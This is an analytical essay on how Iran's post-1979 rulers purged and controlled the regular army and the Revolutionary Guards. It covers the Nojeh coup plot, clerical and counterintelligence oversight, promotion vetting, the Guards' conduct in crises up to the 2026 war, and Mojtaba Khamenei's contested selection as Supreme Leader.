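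Scholars disagree about what Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, wanted to happen to the army. The political scientist Sepehr Zabih claimed in 1982 that Khomeini wanted it to disintegrate. But within weeks of taking power Khomeini said in a speech that the government needed a strong national army, and Schahgaldian thinks he had no consistent view. He may have made up his mind after Kurds rebelled in 1979 and the regular army gave the new regime's militias crucial support. Rose (1984), in *The Post-Revolutionary Purge of Iran's Armed Forces*, believes that this experience persuaded the leadership to protect the army's technical expertise.

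By the autumn of 1979, the policy was to keep the army but change its personnel. Defence minister Mostafa Chamran called demands to abolish it "senseless", as *McNair Paper 48 Chapter 5* records, but promised a purge from the top down.

Dissolving the army would also have been dangerous. *Stumbling out of the Gates* (Thaler 2023) compares Iran with Nicaragua, where the old army fell apart in the country's own 1979 revolution. Nicaragua's new rulers had little reason to fear a coup and prepared for foreign attack, but they let insurgencies take root at home. Iran's rulers worried mainly about coups, even though Iraq was threatening them.

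### Lists, files and dismissals

The purge began on 15 February 1979 with the execution of four of the Shah's top generals. At many bases, junior officers and enlisted men had formed committees during the revolution. These committees, along with Islamic societies and leftist groups, picked out superiors they considered undesirable and sent them to the revolutionary courts. Sometimes the names came from Tehran. Officers who were named could lose their careers or their lives. Khomeini and his aides told officers that they had a religious duty to report corrupt colleagues.

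Most of the men who lost their posts were forced to retire. Some kept their pensions as long as they stayed in Iran, while others got little or nothing.

In 1980 the clerics took over the purge. They revived the Shah's military intelligence organisation as a Political-Ideological Bureau in the defence ministry and put it in charge. Officers could now lose their jobs for drinking, gambling or belonging to the wrong political group. Chamran said in February that officials were reviewing the files of 500 to 700 more people every week, so few can have had a careful hearing. A powerful patron probably helped more than any appeal. Admiral Ahmad Madani, who commanded the navy and governed the province of Khuzestan, kept the radicals away from his men, and the navy lost the fewest people of any service. Parliament reportedly put legal limits on the purges only after the worst was over.

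The table combines Rose's dates for the first two phases with estimates from Schahgaldian and from Gasiorowski's *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (2002).

| Period | Who led the purge | Main targets | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–September 1979 | Committees, Islamic societies and leftists; revolutionary courts | Generals, secret police, officers who had enforced martial law | About 85 executions by mid-year (Gasiorowski); about 250 in eight months (Schahgaldian) |
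| October 1979–September 1980 | Political-Ideological Bureau | Lower ranks, "un-Islamic" officers, suspected plotters | About 12,000 removed since the revolution |
| 1981–84 | The clerics' ruling party and its agents in the army | President Bani-Sadr's appointees, the Mojahedin, communists | About 23,000 removed by early 1986 (Schahgaldian) |

Official figures were unreliable. Chamran said the ground forces alone had lost 7,500 people in December 1979 and January 1980. Two weeks later his undersecretary, Ali Khamenei, put the total for all the services at about 6,000. Counts of executions also depend on whether they include army officers the Shah had lent to his secret police.

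Schahgaldian estimates that almost 17,000 of the 23,000 were officers, about 45 per cent of the officer corps. Among majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, the share was 68 per cent, and nearly all of the Shah's 500 or so generals and admirals were gone. These figures include the national police and the gendarmerie, a rural police force, which suffered most. Within the armed forces themselves, the ground forces lost the most people.

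Rose considers the purge limited in scope and impact. Schahgaldian replies that an earlier paper by Rose undercounted because it relied on official data and on lists in the Tehran press, though his own estimate draws partly on private lists from exiles, who had reasons to stress the damage. William Hickman's 1982 study *Ravaged and Reborn*, which both men used, falls between them. It found the first months "much less severe" than people had thought, but called the overall effect on the army's ability to fight "devastating".

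This dispute is partly about what to measure. If 250,000 deserters made up 60 per cent of the force, the force had about 417,000 people, and the 12,000 dismissals removed less than 3 per cent of them. But most of those dismissed were officers, whom the army could not replace quickly.

### A second army

According to Golkar, Khomeini founded the Revolutionary Guards on 5 May 1979 as a check on the Artesh. At first the Guards mostly protected leading figures and kept public order (Byman 2001, *Iran's Security Policy in the Post-Revolutionary Era*). Their combat units seem to have developed that summer, when the Guards needed better organisation and heavier weapons to fight the Kurds.

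The Guards could not have beaten the Artesh in open battle in 1980, but they made a coup harder to plan. The officers who plotted one that year expected most of the regular forces to join them and saw the Guards and the revolutionary committees as their main opponents. They paid tribal groups to stage uprisings meant to draw the Guards away from Tehran.

### The Nojeh plot

Muhammad Baqir Bani-Amiri, a retired gendarmerie colonel, led the plot's military side. Shapour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, financed it from Paris, mostly or entirely with Iraqi money. Gasiorowski, who interviewed the surviving leaders at length, estimates that 700 to 750 serving and retired military men and police took part, along with 300 to 400 civilians. According to the State Department's *313. Editorial Note*, the plot began with 12 pilots who planned to defect to Iraq with their aircraft.

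On the night of 9–10 July 1980, some 300 paratroopers were supposed to seize the Nojeh air base near Hamadan. About 50 pilots would then take off and bomb Khomeini's home, the Guards' bases and other targets. One jet would break the sound barrier over Tehran to signal commandos to seize the television station.

The plotters had recruited some of the people who were meant to catch them. Two military intelligence officers used personnel files to screen out potential recruits who supported the revolution, and Bani-Amiri paid two men in the Guards' intelligence branch for warnings. To guard against a coup, the regime had ordered the air force to keep its aircraft unarmed. Bani-Amiri told Gasiorowski that in March or April the two military intelligence officers exaggerated the threat from Iraq in their reports, which persuaded their superiors to arm the planes at Nojeh. If he was telling the truth,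 the plotters knew the threat better than the ruler did and exploited that advantage, which is the one that worried McMahon and Slantchev.

At about ten that evening, Guards from Hamadan set up a checkpoint near the base and began arresting paratroopers as they arrived. They caught 50 or 60 during the night. The pilots' contacts never turned up, so the pilots went back to Tehran. Without the sonic boom, the commandos stayed in their safe house.

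Iranian officials said that one of the pilots went to Khamenei's home early on 9 July and confessed, and that a non-commissioned officer told a revolutionary committee about the plot later that day. They also said they had been following the plot for some time. Gasiorowski doubts this, because the security forces had not arrested Bani-Amiri, who was at his headquarters almost continuously in the days before, and made little effort to catch the pilots as they gathered in a Tehran park. The surviving plotters blame two unauthorised telephone calls to Paris on the evening of 9 July. Two confidential sources told Gasiorowski that an Israeli intelligence officer passed on the information, but the first arrests came only about three hours after the calls, which seems too short a time for a message to travel from Paris through Israel to Hamadan.

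The pilot's confession is still the simpler explanation, since a slow and disorganised response could account for the missed arrests. No account credits the clerics the regime had posted to the units. The Guards set up the checkpoint, but they needed someone else's information to know where to put it.

Khomeini demanded death for everyone arrested over the plot. Gasiorowski counts 284 arrests of participants and 144 executions. The CIA's *Iran* gives more than 80 executions of officers and over 600 arrests, and Schahgaldian reports that the government announced the deaths of only about 50 officers. The lower execution figures may cover only officers, or only the first months. The CIA's arrest count is higher, probably because investigators also seized hundreds of people unconnected to the plot. In the following months the regime dismissed another 2,000 to 4,000 military personnel.

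### The bill arrives

Iraq invaded in September 1980, about ten weeks after the plot collapsed. Its forces entered Khuzestan, where the armoured division at Ahvaz was supposed to stop them. Only 20 to 30 of that division's officers had joined the plot, but the regime had also arrested about 250 innocent officers and non-commissioned officers there, roughly ten for every plotter.

Gasiorowski thinks Iran would almost certainly have stopped the invasion sooner without the arrests, executions and dismissals. He writes that the Ahvaz division and the air force did almost nothing in the first weeks. But Schahgaldian found that the air force performed impressively in the earliest days, so Gasiorowski's argument is stronger for the division than for the air force.

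Other problems added to the damage from the purges. The new government had halved conscription to 12 months, cancelled arms contracts and expelled foreign technicians, and most of the soldiers had gone home. Even without the purges, many officers would have had few men to command and aircraft they couldn't maintain. Control measures caused further trouble once the fighting started. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists political and religious interference in tactics and supply, and constant feuding between the army and the Guards. Thaler concludes that only the hesitancy of the Iraqi forces saved the regime.

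The government then had to ask some of its victims for help. It released imprisoned pilots who agreed to fight, including some from the Nojeh plot. The official who had supervised the investigation said 51 plotters went free this way, though the authorities later rearrested some of them. By the summer of 1983 an estimated 3,000 retired officers had also returned. Most had lost their posts for "un-Islamic" behaviour and had no deep loyalty to the Shah. Some came back out of patriotism, and others because they were unemployed and had families to support.

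### Clerics in the barracks

The Ideological-Political Organization (IPO) of the Artesh grew out of the body that ran the purge. Schahgaldian, who calls it the Political-Ideological Directorate, describes it as it was in the mid-1980s. It officially belonged to the defence ministry but answered to the Islamic Republican Party, which the ruling clerics controlled. It placed clerics at every level from the joint staff to the battalion, while Islamic societies filled this role in companies and platoons.

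These societies ran political classes, seminars and daily prayers. They also taught soldiers to read, organised recreation, informed on soldiers and screened non-commissioned officers for promotion. The societies handled leave requests too, so a conscript who wanted leave needed the goodwill of people who knew whether he came to prayers. Officers needed clerical connections or a clerical background to advance.

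Other clerics had power over operations. The Supreme Defence Council, which directed the war, sent the divisions representatives who could veto some of the field commanders' decisions. Khomeini's personal representatives at the bases apparently had to approve certain missions. This was close to dual command and gave these clerics much more power than the IPO later had. Former officers told Schahgaldian that clerics soon interfered much less in military matters, which suggests that Iran, like the Soviet Union in 1942, found the practice too damaging in wartime.

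### Belief, conformity or withdrawal?

Schahgaldian concluded that Islamic indoctrination had only a superficial influence on many serving officers, and he called the Artesh one of the least religious state bodies in Iran. His evidence is biased, because 18 of his 56 interviewees were generals or admirals, and at least 12 had left Iran before March 1979 and so never attended the indoctrination classes. But he also found that a growing number of junior officers accepted the regime's ideology, and that these officers were becoming the most powerful group in the regular forces.

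Some of those junior officers had another reason for loyalty. The purge had emptied the ranks above them, and they rose quickly.

Outward conformity was more common than belief. Schahgaldian describes a "reign of terror" in which officers distrusted one another and complied to protect themselves. Three or more officers from different branches supposedly could not meet without someone reporting it. Yet one air force pilot told him that in late 1983 he talked with his squadron for nearly two weeks about his plan to hijack a transport plane before he did it. Nobody stopped him, and the authorities did not punish his family. This is one man's story, but it suggests that the informers were less effective than officers feared.

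The officers stayed interested in politics but gave up political action. They followed foreign broadcasts and discussed the news more than they had under the Shah, and the war gave them pride in defending the country. Bani-Sadr had defended the armed forces after the Nojeh plot, but the army is not known to have tried to save him when the clerics drove him from office in June 1981. Most of its units were at the front by then, far from Tehran, so distance may have restrained them as much as vetting did.

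This division of labour still held in 2019. According to Golkar, the leadership keeps the Artesh out of politics and Iranians respect it as a national force, while the Guards' job is to defend the regime.

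## How do clerics control Iran's Revolutionary Guards?

A force strong enough to stop a coup by the Artesh could also carry one out. Iran's Supreme Leader therefore watches the Guards through clerics and counterintelligence officers who don't take orders from the Guards' commander. Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader from 1989 until his death in 2026, built up most of this system. The clerics strongly influence what Guardsmen learn and who gets promoted, but they have less influence over military decisions than the Guards' charter suggests. The Guards also train and pay many of these clerics.

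### Three chains to one man

Golkar describes three parallel structures in the Guards: the commanders, the Ideological-Political Organization (IPO) and the Protection of Intelligence organization (OPI). The charters of both the Guards and the Artesh require all three at every level from the joint staff to the platoon. Each answers to the Supreme Leader through a separate office. The table combines Golkar's account with IranWire's *The Revolutionary Guards*, an online guide to the force.

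| Structure | The Leader's office above it | Main job in the Guards | Hold over an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Military Bureau, which handles appointments and dismissals | Operations and military training | Performance ratings and recommendations |
| IPO | Ideological-Political Office | Teaching, propaganda and ideological vetting | Can refuse to confirm his ideological competence |
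| OPI | General Office for the Protection of Intelligence | Counterintelligence and surveillance of the Guards' own members | Can refuse him security clearance or arrest him |

Khamenei also filled many posts below the commander-in-chief. *Moving to a post-Khamenei era* (Abdi, 2024) lists eleven Guards posts that he filled personally, including the commanders of the ground, naval and missile forces. He also appointed a cleric to each of those forces and to every provincial corps. A commander-in-chief of the Guards therefore worked with deputies and force commanders who owed their jobs to Khamenei, not to him. According to IranWire, Khamenei once appointed the head of the Guards' strategy centre without consulting their commander.

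Of the three, the OPI intrudes most on daily life. It has summoned men for wearing short sleeves or blue jeans and banned smartphones on Guards bases, though the ban has apparently had limited success. It is separate from the Guards' Intelligence Organization, which spies on the public and answers to the Guards' own leadership.

In 2002 Khamenei added a Commanders' Bureau to watch senior officers. It also has people inside the IPO and OPI. The bureau relies on commanders' reports about their own forces, so it is unlikely to catch a careful liar. It may still be useful if the Leader's staff compare those reports with what the OPI tells them.

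### What can the Leader's cleric overrule?

The senior cleric in the Guards is the Supreme Leader's representative, who runs the IPO and reports to the Leader, not to the Guards' commander. His powers come from the charter that Iran's parliament passed in September 1982, translated in Iran Data Portal's *Constitution of the Revolutionary Guards* (1982). Article 33 lets him supervise all the Guards' affairs and check whether commanders' decisions conform to Islamic law and the Leader's guidance. If he finds a violation, the officials responsible are "obliged to reconsider their decision".

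The cleric's right to object is much weaker than a veto. If a Guards battalion commander ordered his men to occupy a road bridge near the capital, the cleric could object that the Leader had not approved it. But the charter does not suspend an order while the commander reconsiders it, so a commander plotting a coup could promise to reconsider and proceed anyway. Trotsky's commissar could have countermanded the order, whereas the Iranian cleric would have to telephone his superiors and hope that the Leader could stop the battalion in time. IranWire interprets the article more strongly, as requiring commanders to correct their decisions, but the translated text does not include that requirement.

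The representative could veto resolutions of the Guards' Supreme Council, a body of senior officers that met weekly to agree on strategy and plans. Its meetings were valid only if he or his deputy attended. IranWire reports that the council ended in 1989, though it also cites Golkar's view that a command council still exists in some form. If the original council did end, the clerics lost their clearest formal power over military plans.

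Even the representative's power to review decisions seems narrower in practice than in the charter. According to IranWire, his supervision office checks only ideological and political training, not military, security or economic activities. Abdi writes that he oversees all commanders' decisions, but she is summarising the charter. IranWire's account is more believable, because few clerics could judge a missile deployment, and a commander with a profitable construction contract has good reason to keep them away from it.

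The clerics gained more control over teaching. In 1982 the units for ideological education and propaganda were under the commander-in-chief, although the Leader or his representative had to approve what they taught and published. Khamenei later moved this work to the representative's office, along with the Political Bureau, which tells the Guards how to interpret events at home and abroad.

### A major seeks promotion

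A Guards major must spend at least four years in his rank before he can become a lieutenant colonel, under a law from the early 1990s translated in Iran Data Portal's *Revolutionary Guards Employment Law* (1992). An evaluation commission scores his competence, discipline, fitness, any dangerous missions, and his results in military and ideological training. It also considers his morals, his observance of Islamic standards and his political reliability. A high score can bring his promotion forward by up to a year, and a low one can delay it by six months or more.

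A guardsman's commander has the most influence at this stage. The Inspection Bureau, which answers to the commanders, helps identify men who deserve promotion and manages the process. But a commander's recommendation is not enough to get a man promoted.

The IPO must also confirm the major's ideological competence. Attending mosque and pro-regime rallies improves his chances. He may legally follow the religious rulings of an ayatollah other than the Supreme Leader, but this would disqualify him from promotion. Since 2010 the Guards have also assessed their members under twelve headings, which cover a member's knowledge of the resurrection, his skill in martial arts, his wife's veil and the simplicity of his household appliances. He is also expected to avoid flattery and to offer "comprehensive defense of the Supreme Leader".

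The OPI then decides whether he is a security risk. It might object to a newspaper interview he gave without permission, or to his friendship with a politician who has fallen out with the Leader. Parviz Fatah, a former Guardsman, served as energy minister under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who later quarrelled with Khamenei. Fatah waited years for the OPI to approve his return to the Guards because it feared his first loyalty was to Ahmadinejad.

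Either the IPO or the OPI can therefore block the major's promotion, even if his commander supports it. Golkar reports tension between the Guards' commander and the head of the OPI over such refusals. IranWire reports that the cleric assigned to the Ground Forces is in charge of "any promotions" there. This is hard to reconcile with the commanders' role in Golkar's account, unless it means that the cleric must approve each promotion.

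The Supreme Leader must approve any promotion above second brigadier general, the lowest of the Guards' five general ranks. Loyalists can rise unusually fast. In 2010 Farzad Ismaili, a colonel in the Artesh (Iran's regular military), jumped two ranks to brigadier general and took command of the Artesh's air defence force.

A patient plotter could satisfy much of this vetting by going to mosque and buying a cheap refrigerator.

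### Who hears about a coup?

The Artesh also has an OPI. Article 16 of its charter requires the OPI's chief to report any suspected coup promptly to the attorney general and the commander of the Guards. If an informer hears an Artesh colonel discussing a coup, the warning should therefore reach a commander whose troops can arrest the colonel. The rule was meant to give the Guards a regular source inside the army. In July 1980 they had probably depended on a last-minute confession to stop the Nojeh plot.

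It also makes it harder for Artesh generals to keep a plot among themselves. Even if they all joined, they would still have to recruit or deceive an OPI chief whom the Supreme Leader appointed.

The Guards' commander has a right to hear about a suspected Artesh plot at once, but Golkar mentions no equivalent rule for telling the Artesh about a plot in the Guards. The Guards' OPI reports to the Supreme Leader, who would have to find someone to stop the plot. The Artesh might be able to help, since it had about 350,000 men in 2018, including conscripts, compared with 180,000 in the Guards. But its commanders would have to wait for the Leader to tell them. Counterbalancing therefore protects the Leader better against the Artesh, which he distrusts, than against the Guards, which he relies on.

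### Instructors and political guides

The Guards had more than 9,000 ideological instructors in 2018. They also had a network of political guides, who defend the leadership's policies and answer awkward questions, such as why Iran didn't give up its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The network began in 1997 and had more than 8,000 guides in 2008, 12,000 in 2011 and 14,000 in 2013. According to a Guards colonel, 40 per cent of the guides were clerics and the rest soldiers.

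After the disputed presidential election of 2009, each guide received a group of 20 to 50 Guards to support and monitor. Because the guides did both jobs, a Guardsman who confided his doubts was also giving his guide something to report, so the men with the most serious doubts would have had good reason to keep quiet.

At 20 people each, 14,000 guides would have covered 280,000 people, far more than the Guards' own strength. Either many guides had no group, or the groups included members of the Basij, the Guards' militia. The staffing figures come from Iranian officials and official media, so they are better evidence of what the IPO wanted to build than of what the guides achieved.

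The share of Guards and Basij training spent on ideology also rose, from about 20 per cent in 2002–03 to 30 per cent in 2008–09. The head of the Guards' Imam Hussein University has since said that religious, spiritual and political subjects make up more than half of instruction. His figure seems to refer to the courses Guards take as they advance through their careers, so it may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Unless the courses became longer, the increase in ideological training left less time for military subjects.

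Until 2009, Guards took a one-month refresher course every three years. Since then they have taken a ten-day course every year. The total training time is about the same, but instructors see each man three times as often. The instructors have also been replacing lectures with discussion, which suggests that the lectures weren't working very well.

### How did the Guards vote in 1997?

In the 1997 presidential election, the IPO backed the conservative Ali Akbar Nateq Nuri, although the Guards' charter forbids them to act as a political party. Mohammad Khatami, a moderate cleric, won with 69 per cent of the vote. Golkar cites "some reports" that about 73 per cent of the Guards voted for him. If so, the Guards supported Khatami at a slightly higher rate than the general public did, despite the IPO's backing for his opponent.

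The figure is too unreliable to support that comparison. Golkar takes it from a policy brief published in 2009, twelve years after the election, and does not explain how anyone counted the Guards' votes. Guardsmen would have had reason to lie in a survey, and returns from polling stations near their bases could have included votes from their wives and neighbours. It is safer to say only that many Guards probably voted for Khatami.

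The leadership's reaction is better evidence of a problem. Golkar writes that the reported vote came as a shock and led the leadership to try harder to make the Guards submit to Khamenei. He partly blames the recruits of the 1990s, who were less zealous than the Guards' founders.

Guardsmen who voted for Khatami were not rebelling, because the Guardian Council, half of whose members the Supreme Leader appoints, had approved him as a candidate. The Guards later helped to block his reforms, and in 1999 twenty-four of their commanders threatened his government with a coup over its support for student protesters. The IPO had failed to control how Guardsmen voted, but the Leader was still able to use them. Some may well have voted for Khatami and then obeyed orders to act against his supporters.

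The leadership also changed whom it recruited. Since 2010 the Guards have preferred conscripts who are already active in the Basij. A colonel in Khuzestan province said such conscripts made up more than 70 per cent of the Guards' draftees. Career recruits often need a nomination from the personnel department and the IPO, and it helps to have a parent in the Guards or a relative who died in war. Golkar thinks men who joined after 2000 are more committed than those who joined in the 1990s.

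He may be right that the classes build loyalty, but selection probably explains part of it. If the Guards choose young men who already support the regime, their members will be more loyal whether or not the classes change anyone's mind. The same problem affects the research Golkar cites, which found much stronger devotion to the Leader among the Guards than in Iranian society. To find out what the classes add, researchers would have to compare Guardsmen with Basij members whom the Guards had rejected, or test the same recruits before and after training.

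### The commander who removed his overseer

Ali Saidi, a cleric, became head of the Guards' OPI in 1983, during the war with Iraq. He clashed with Mohsen Rezaei, the Guards' commander, who asked Khomeini to dismiss him in 1986. Khomeini agreed and, on Rezaei's advice, replaced Saidi with Ahmad Vahidi, an intelligence official. Golkar describes the dismissal alongside the disputes over refused clearances, but doesn't say what Saidi and Rezaei had quarrelled about.

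Only the Supreme Leader can dismiss the head of the OPI. This rule was meant to protect the OPI head from the commander of the Guards, whom he monitors, but it did not help Saidi once Khomeini had decided that Rezaei, the commander, was more useful. The country was at war, and Khomeini could probably replace a counterintelligence chief more easily than the commander of the Guards. Saidi's successor, Vahidi, then had to monitor Rezaei, who had recommended him for the job.

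Saidi's career recovered under Khamenei. According to Golkar's list, he ran the OPI again from 1989 to 1993, while Rezaei was still in command. In 2001 he became deputy head of the Guards' IPO, and from 2006 he was the Supreme Leader's representative. He expanded ideological training and pushed the Guards further into politics. Around 2018 Khamenei put him in charge of the office that supervises the IPOs of all the armed forces.

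Rezaei also held high office decades after his quarrel with Saidi. The Jerusalem Post reports that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, appointed Rezaei as his representative on the Supreme National Security Council in 2026. Saidi had come back from dismissal, much as some directors of North Korea's General Political Bureau did.

### Whose clerics are they?

The IPO recruits the clerics who oversee the Guards mainly from two clerical organisations that belong to the Guards themselves. According to their head, these organisations have 150,000 members. About 500 clerics a year train for service in the Guards at an academy in Qom, Iran's main seminary city. IranWire reports that courses there last between 75 days and four months. Clerics in the Guards earn more than they would in other state jobs, including teaching, and also gain status.

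Golkar describes a growing group of clerics who wear seminary dress but work in security. Gholam Hossein Ramazani ran counterintelligence in the police and later in the Guards. In 2017 he took over the Supreme Leader's office that supervises all the OPIs, which three Artesh generals had led before him. Hossein Taeb, another cleric, led the Guards' intelligence branch, according to RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0*. The Guards' OPI may also have interests of its own. The Government of Canada's *The evolving role and limitations of Iran's security apparatus* describes it as having developed "an organisational and political life of its own".

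A cleric who hopes for another job in the Guards has a reason not to make enemies there. He may overlook a popular general's business deals, or report them only after the general has fallen from favour. He may also come to share the general's views. When many seminarians wanted to stay out of politics, Saidi sided with the Guards against them, criticising the seminaries and insisting that clerics should be revolutionary.

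The Guards also watch the clergy. The two organisations that supply the IPO also keep clerics in line. In October 1997 some of their agents wrecked the home of Ayatollah Hossein Ali Montazeri, once Khomeini's chosen successor, after he questioned Khamenei's religious credentials. Montazeri remained under house arrest until 2003. A young cleric who reports on a Guards commander therefore has to consider that the commander's colleagues might retaliate.

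The Supreme Leader still appoints the most senior overseers and can dismiss them, so they have a strong reason to report what he wants to know. They would probably support him against a disloyal commander as long as he seemed likely to win. They are much less likely to defend the clergy as a whole against the Guards. In 2018 one cleric in the IPO pointed out the danger in this, asking how anyone could call clerics ignorant and then accept the authority of a leader whom clerics had elected.

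Clerical control therefore depends heavily on the Leader's strength. Abdi expected in 2024 that Khamenei's successor would rely on the Guards more than Khamenei had, because none of the likely candidates had his standing. Williams (2026) cites analysts who thought the Guards' political influence had grown further by March 2026, amid war and the change of leader. A month later, Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's Revolutionary Guards tighten grip on power as civilian leadership sidelined*, described them as overruling civilian leaders and answering only to the Supreme Leader. If the new Leader relies on the Guards too much to dismiss one of their commanders, even an honest report from his representative may not help him much.

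## Whom did Iran's forces obey in its crises?

The Revolutionary Guards sided with the Supreme Leader in every major crisis from 1999 to 2025, and none of their units is known to have turned on him. But most of these crises were weak tests of obedience, because the Guards' commanders wanted the same outcome as he did. The war of 2026 was a much harder test, because American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on its first day and the Guards had no Supreme Leader to obey for eight days.

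### Two presidents

When students rioted in Tehran in July 1999, 24 commanders sent President Khatami a letter accusing him of betraying the revolution and threatening to act on their own if he did not crush the protests. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) names Mohammad Ali Jafari and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, then head of the Guards' air force, among them. Ghalibaf later boasted that he had beaten students with a baton.

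Khatami was the elected president but did not command the Guards. Khamenei did, and it is unclear whether he knew of the letter beforehand. He evidently did not hold it against the men who signed it, because he later gave one of them, Jafari, command of the Guards. Ghalibaf ran the national police from 2000 to 2005. When protests broke out again in 2003, he asked the Supreme National Security Council for permission to use lethal force.

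In 2009 crowds protested against the re-election of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, which they said the authorities had rigged. Jafari's Guards and the Basij suppressed the protests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC)* repeats an allegation that the Guards helped fix the vote. Some Western scholars concluded that Ahmadinejad and the Guards had carried out a coup against the clergy.

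In 2011 the Guards backed Khamenei against President Ahmadinejad, although they had good reason to be grateful to the president. According to Raz Zimmt in INSS's *Is Iran Really Turning from Islamic Theocracy to Military Autocracy?*, 19 of the 42 ministers in Ahmadinejad's second government had served in the Guards. The two men fell out that April, when Khamenei refused to accept the intelligence minister's resignation, and Ahmadinejad finished his term isolated. Zimmt adds that the Guards were also protecting their own interests, but this is still the best evidence from before 2026 that they would choose the Leader over a politician who had rewarded them.

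Khamenei could also dismiss powerful Guardsmen. Hossein Taeb, a cleric who had led the Basij in 2009, ran the Guards' Intelligence Organization for 13 years. The New York Times, quoted in JNS's *Mojtaba Khamenei appoints 6 new chiefs to Iran's war-ravaged command*, wrote that people considered him almost as powerful as Khamenei. Khamenei removed him in 2022, apparently without trouble, after Turkey exposed a plot against Israeli tourists.

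### The protests of 2022 and 2026

Protests spread across Iran in 2022 after the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the police had detained over her headscarf. The interior minister, Ahmad Vahidi, oversaw the police response. The Council on Foreign Relations reports accusations that the Guards and the Basij beat, shot, sexually assaulted and tortured protesters.

New protests began at the end of 2025. Eghtesad Online's *Gen. Vahidi named new deputy commander in chief of IRGC* (2025) reported that Khamenei made Vahidi deputy commander of the Guards on 31 December. In January the regime killed far more protesters than before. Khamenei himself spoke of "thousands" of dead. The Institute for the Study of War writes that tens of thousands were killed in a few days, and Iran International, an exile broadcaster that opposes the regime, puts the number at 36,500 or more. Khamenei had no reason to exaggerate,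 so his figure is a reasonable minimum, but the higher figures are much less certain.

The Institute and the Council identify the officials in charge during these crackdowns, but neither cites an order to shoot or examines whether anyone refused one, so their accounts would miss a conscript who aimed over people's heads or a Basij member who stayed at home. Their accounts show that enough men obeyed to crush the protests each time. This was a harder test of obedience than Cuba's army faced in 1994 or 2021, because the Guards and their militia did much of the violence themselves. But they also had a lot to lose if the protesters won, so their conduct doesn't show whether they were obeying Khamenei or defending themselves.

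### Two wars

In June 2025 Israel killed the Guards' commander, Hossein Salami, and the chief of staff of the armed forces, Mohammad Bagheri. Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, replaced them by decree, which is how the system was designed to work. He promoted Mohammad Pakpour to lead the Guards and, as Dawn reported, gave Pakpour's old job as head of their ground force to Mohammad Karami. News Arena India reported that he also moved the commander of the Artesh into Bagheri's post and put Amir Hatami in command of the Artesh.

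According to Dawn, Pakpour himself put Majid Khademi in charge of the Guards' Intelligence Organization. Khademi, who had until then watched the Guards as head of the OPI, their internal counterintelligence body, now worked for their commander.

The second war began on 28 February 2026. JNS reports that about 50 Iranian leaders, including Khamenei, were killed at the outset. His duties passed to an interim council of three. NDTV lists its members as President Masoud Pezeshkian, the judiciary chief Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and the cleric Alireza Arafi. Vahidi took over the Guards.

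The Guards kept fighting as an organized force. They went on firing missiles, and by 9 March Iran had widened its attacks to oil and water facilities in the Gulf states, according to Fortune (2026). The Institute for the Study of War writes that Vahidi oversaw the missile and drone attacks. Another Guards general, Ali Abdollahi, ran the headquarters for wartime joint operations.

It is less clear that the Guards were obeying the interim council. On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised to the Gulf states and said the council had decided that Iran would stop attacking them. The Guards' generals were furious. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards*, report that Pezeshkian had to back down, and the attacks continued. This is the clearest sign that the Guards did not treat the council as their commander. But only one of its three members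 had spoken, and there is no published order from the council that the Guards disobeyed.

There is much less evidence about the Artesh. There is no sign that it split or fought the Guards. The National (2026) reported that one of its generals, Kioumars Heydari, became deputy chief of staff of all the armed forces in August. The leadership therefore still trusted at least some Artesh officers. None of this shows how well Artesh units fought or who gave them orders.

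### How did Mojtaba Khamenei become Leader?

The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 senior clerics, chooses the Supreme Leader. On 8 March it picked Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had spent years in his father's office. According to Janes, his main work there was coordinating with the intelligence services and the Guards. The office supervised the Guards, and their generals knew him well.

The most detailed account is Fassihi's *Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries* (2026), which draws on interviews with twelve anonymous officials, clerics and Guardsmen. They told her that Mojtaba won a two-thirds majority in a first vote on 3 March. Ali Larijani, the head of the national security council, then had the announcement called off, saying it would put Mojtaba's life at risk. Larijani and other opponents used the delay to argue that an online vote was invalid. Two of the dead Leader's closest aides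 also told the Assembly's board that he had not wanted any relative to succeed him, and produced a written will to that effect.

Pezeshkian apologized to the Gulf states during this dispute. Vahidi and Jafari pressed the Assembly to hold a final vote at once. Taeb phoned all 88 members and told them that voting for Mojtaba was a religious duty.

The official version comes mainly from Mohsen Heidari, an Assembly member who supported Mojtaba. The table compares his public statements, as reported by Hafezi and McDowall and by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, with what Fassihi's sources told her.

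| Point | Heidari | Fassihi's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Final meeting | In person; members travelled in haste under guard | Online; couriers collected sealed ballots |
| Candidates | Sadegh Larijani and Arafi at first; Heidari and others had Mojtaba added | Mojtaba, Arafi, former president Hassan Rouhani and Khomeini's grandson Hassan |
| Result | 85 to 90 per cent of those present | 59 of 88 votes |
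| Outside influence | No campaigning or manoeuvring | Pressure from Guards commanders and Taeb; counter-lobbying by moderates |

The two results are compatible. If 59 votes made up 85 to 90 per cent of those cast, between 66 and 69 members took part and about 20 did not. According to Iran International's *Cleric says some Assembly members not informed of meeting* (2026), Heidari admitted that some members had not known about the meeting even though they were in Qom, where it took place. Others may have stayed away on purpose. Iran International's *IRGC presses for Mojtaba Khamenei leadership as dissent grows* (2026) cites two sources in members' offices who said before the final vote that at least eight members would boycott an emergency session because of "heavy pressure" from the Guards.

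The 59 votes for Mojtaba were the fewest that could make up two-thirds of the 88-member Assembly, though Fassihi calls them a clear two-thirds majority. If Mojtaba needed two-thirds of the whole Assembly, pressure on a single member could have decided the outcome.

There is good evidence that Guards commanders lobbied for Mojtaba. Fassihi's sources and the five people Hafezi and McDowall interviewed describe it, and the two accounts are independent unless some of the same people spoke to both. Heidari's claim that there was no manoeuvring is also hard to believe, because Ali Moalemi, another member who opposed the moderates, complained publicly that outsiders were trying to influence the Assembly. He was accusing the moderates, but his complaint shows that somebody was lobbying.

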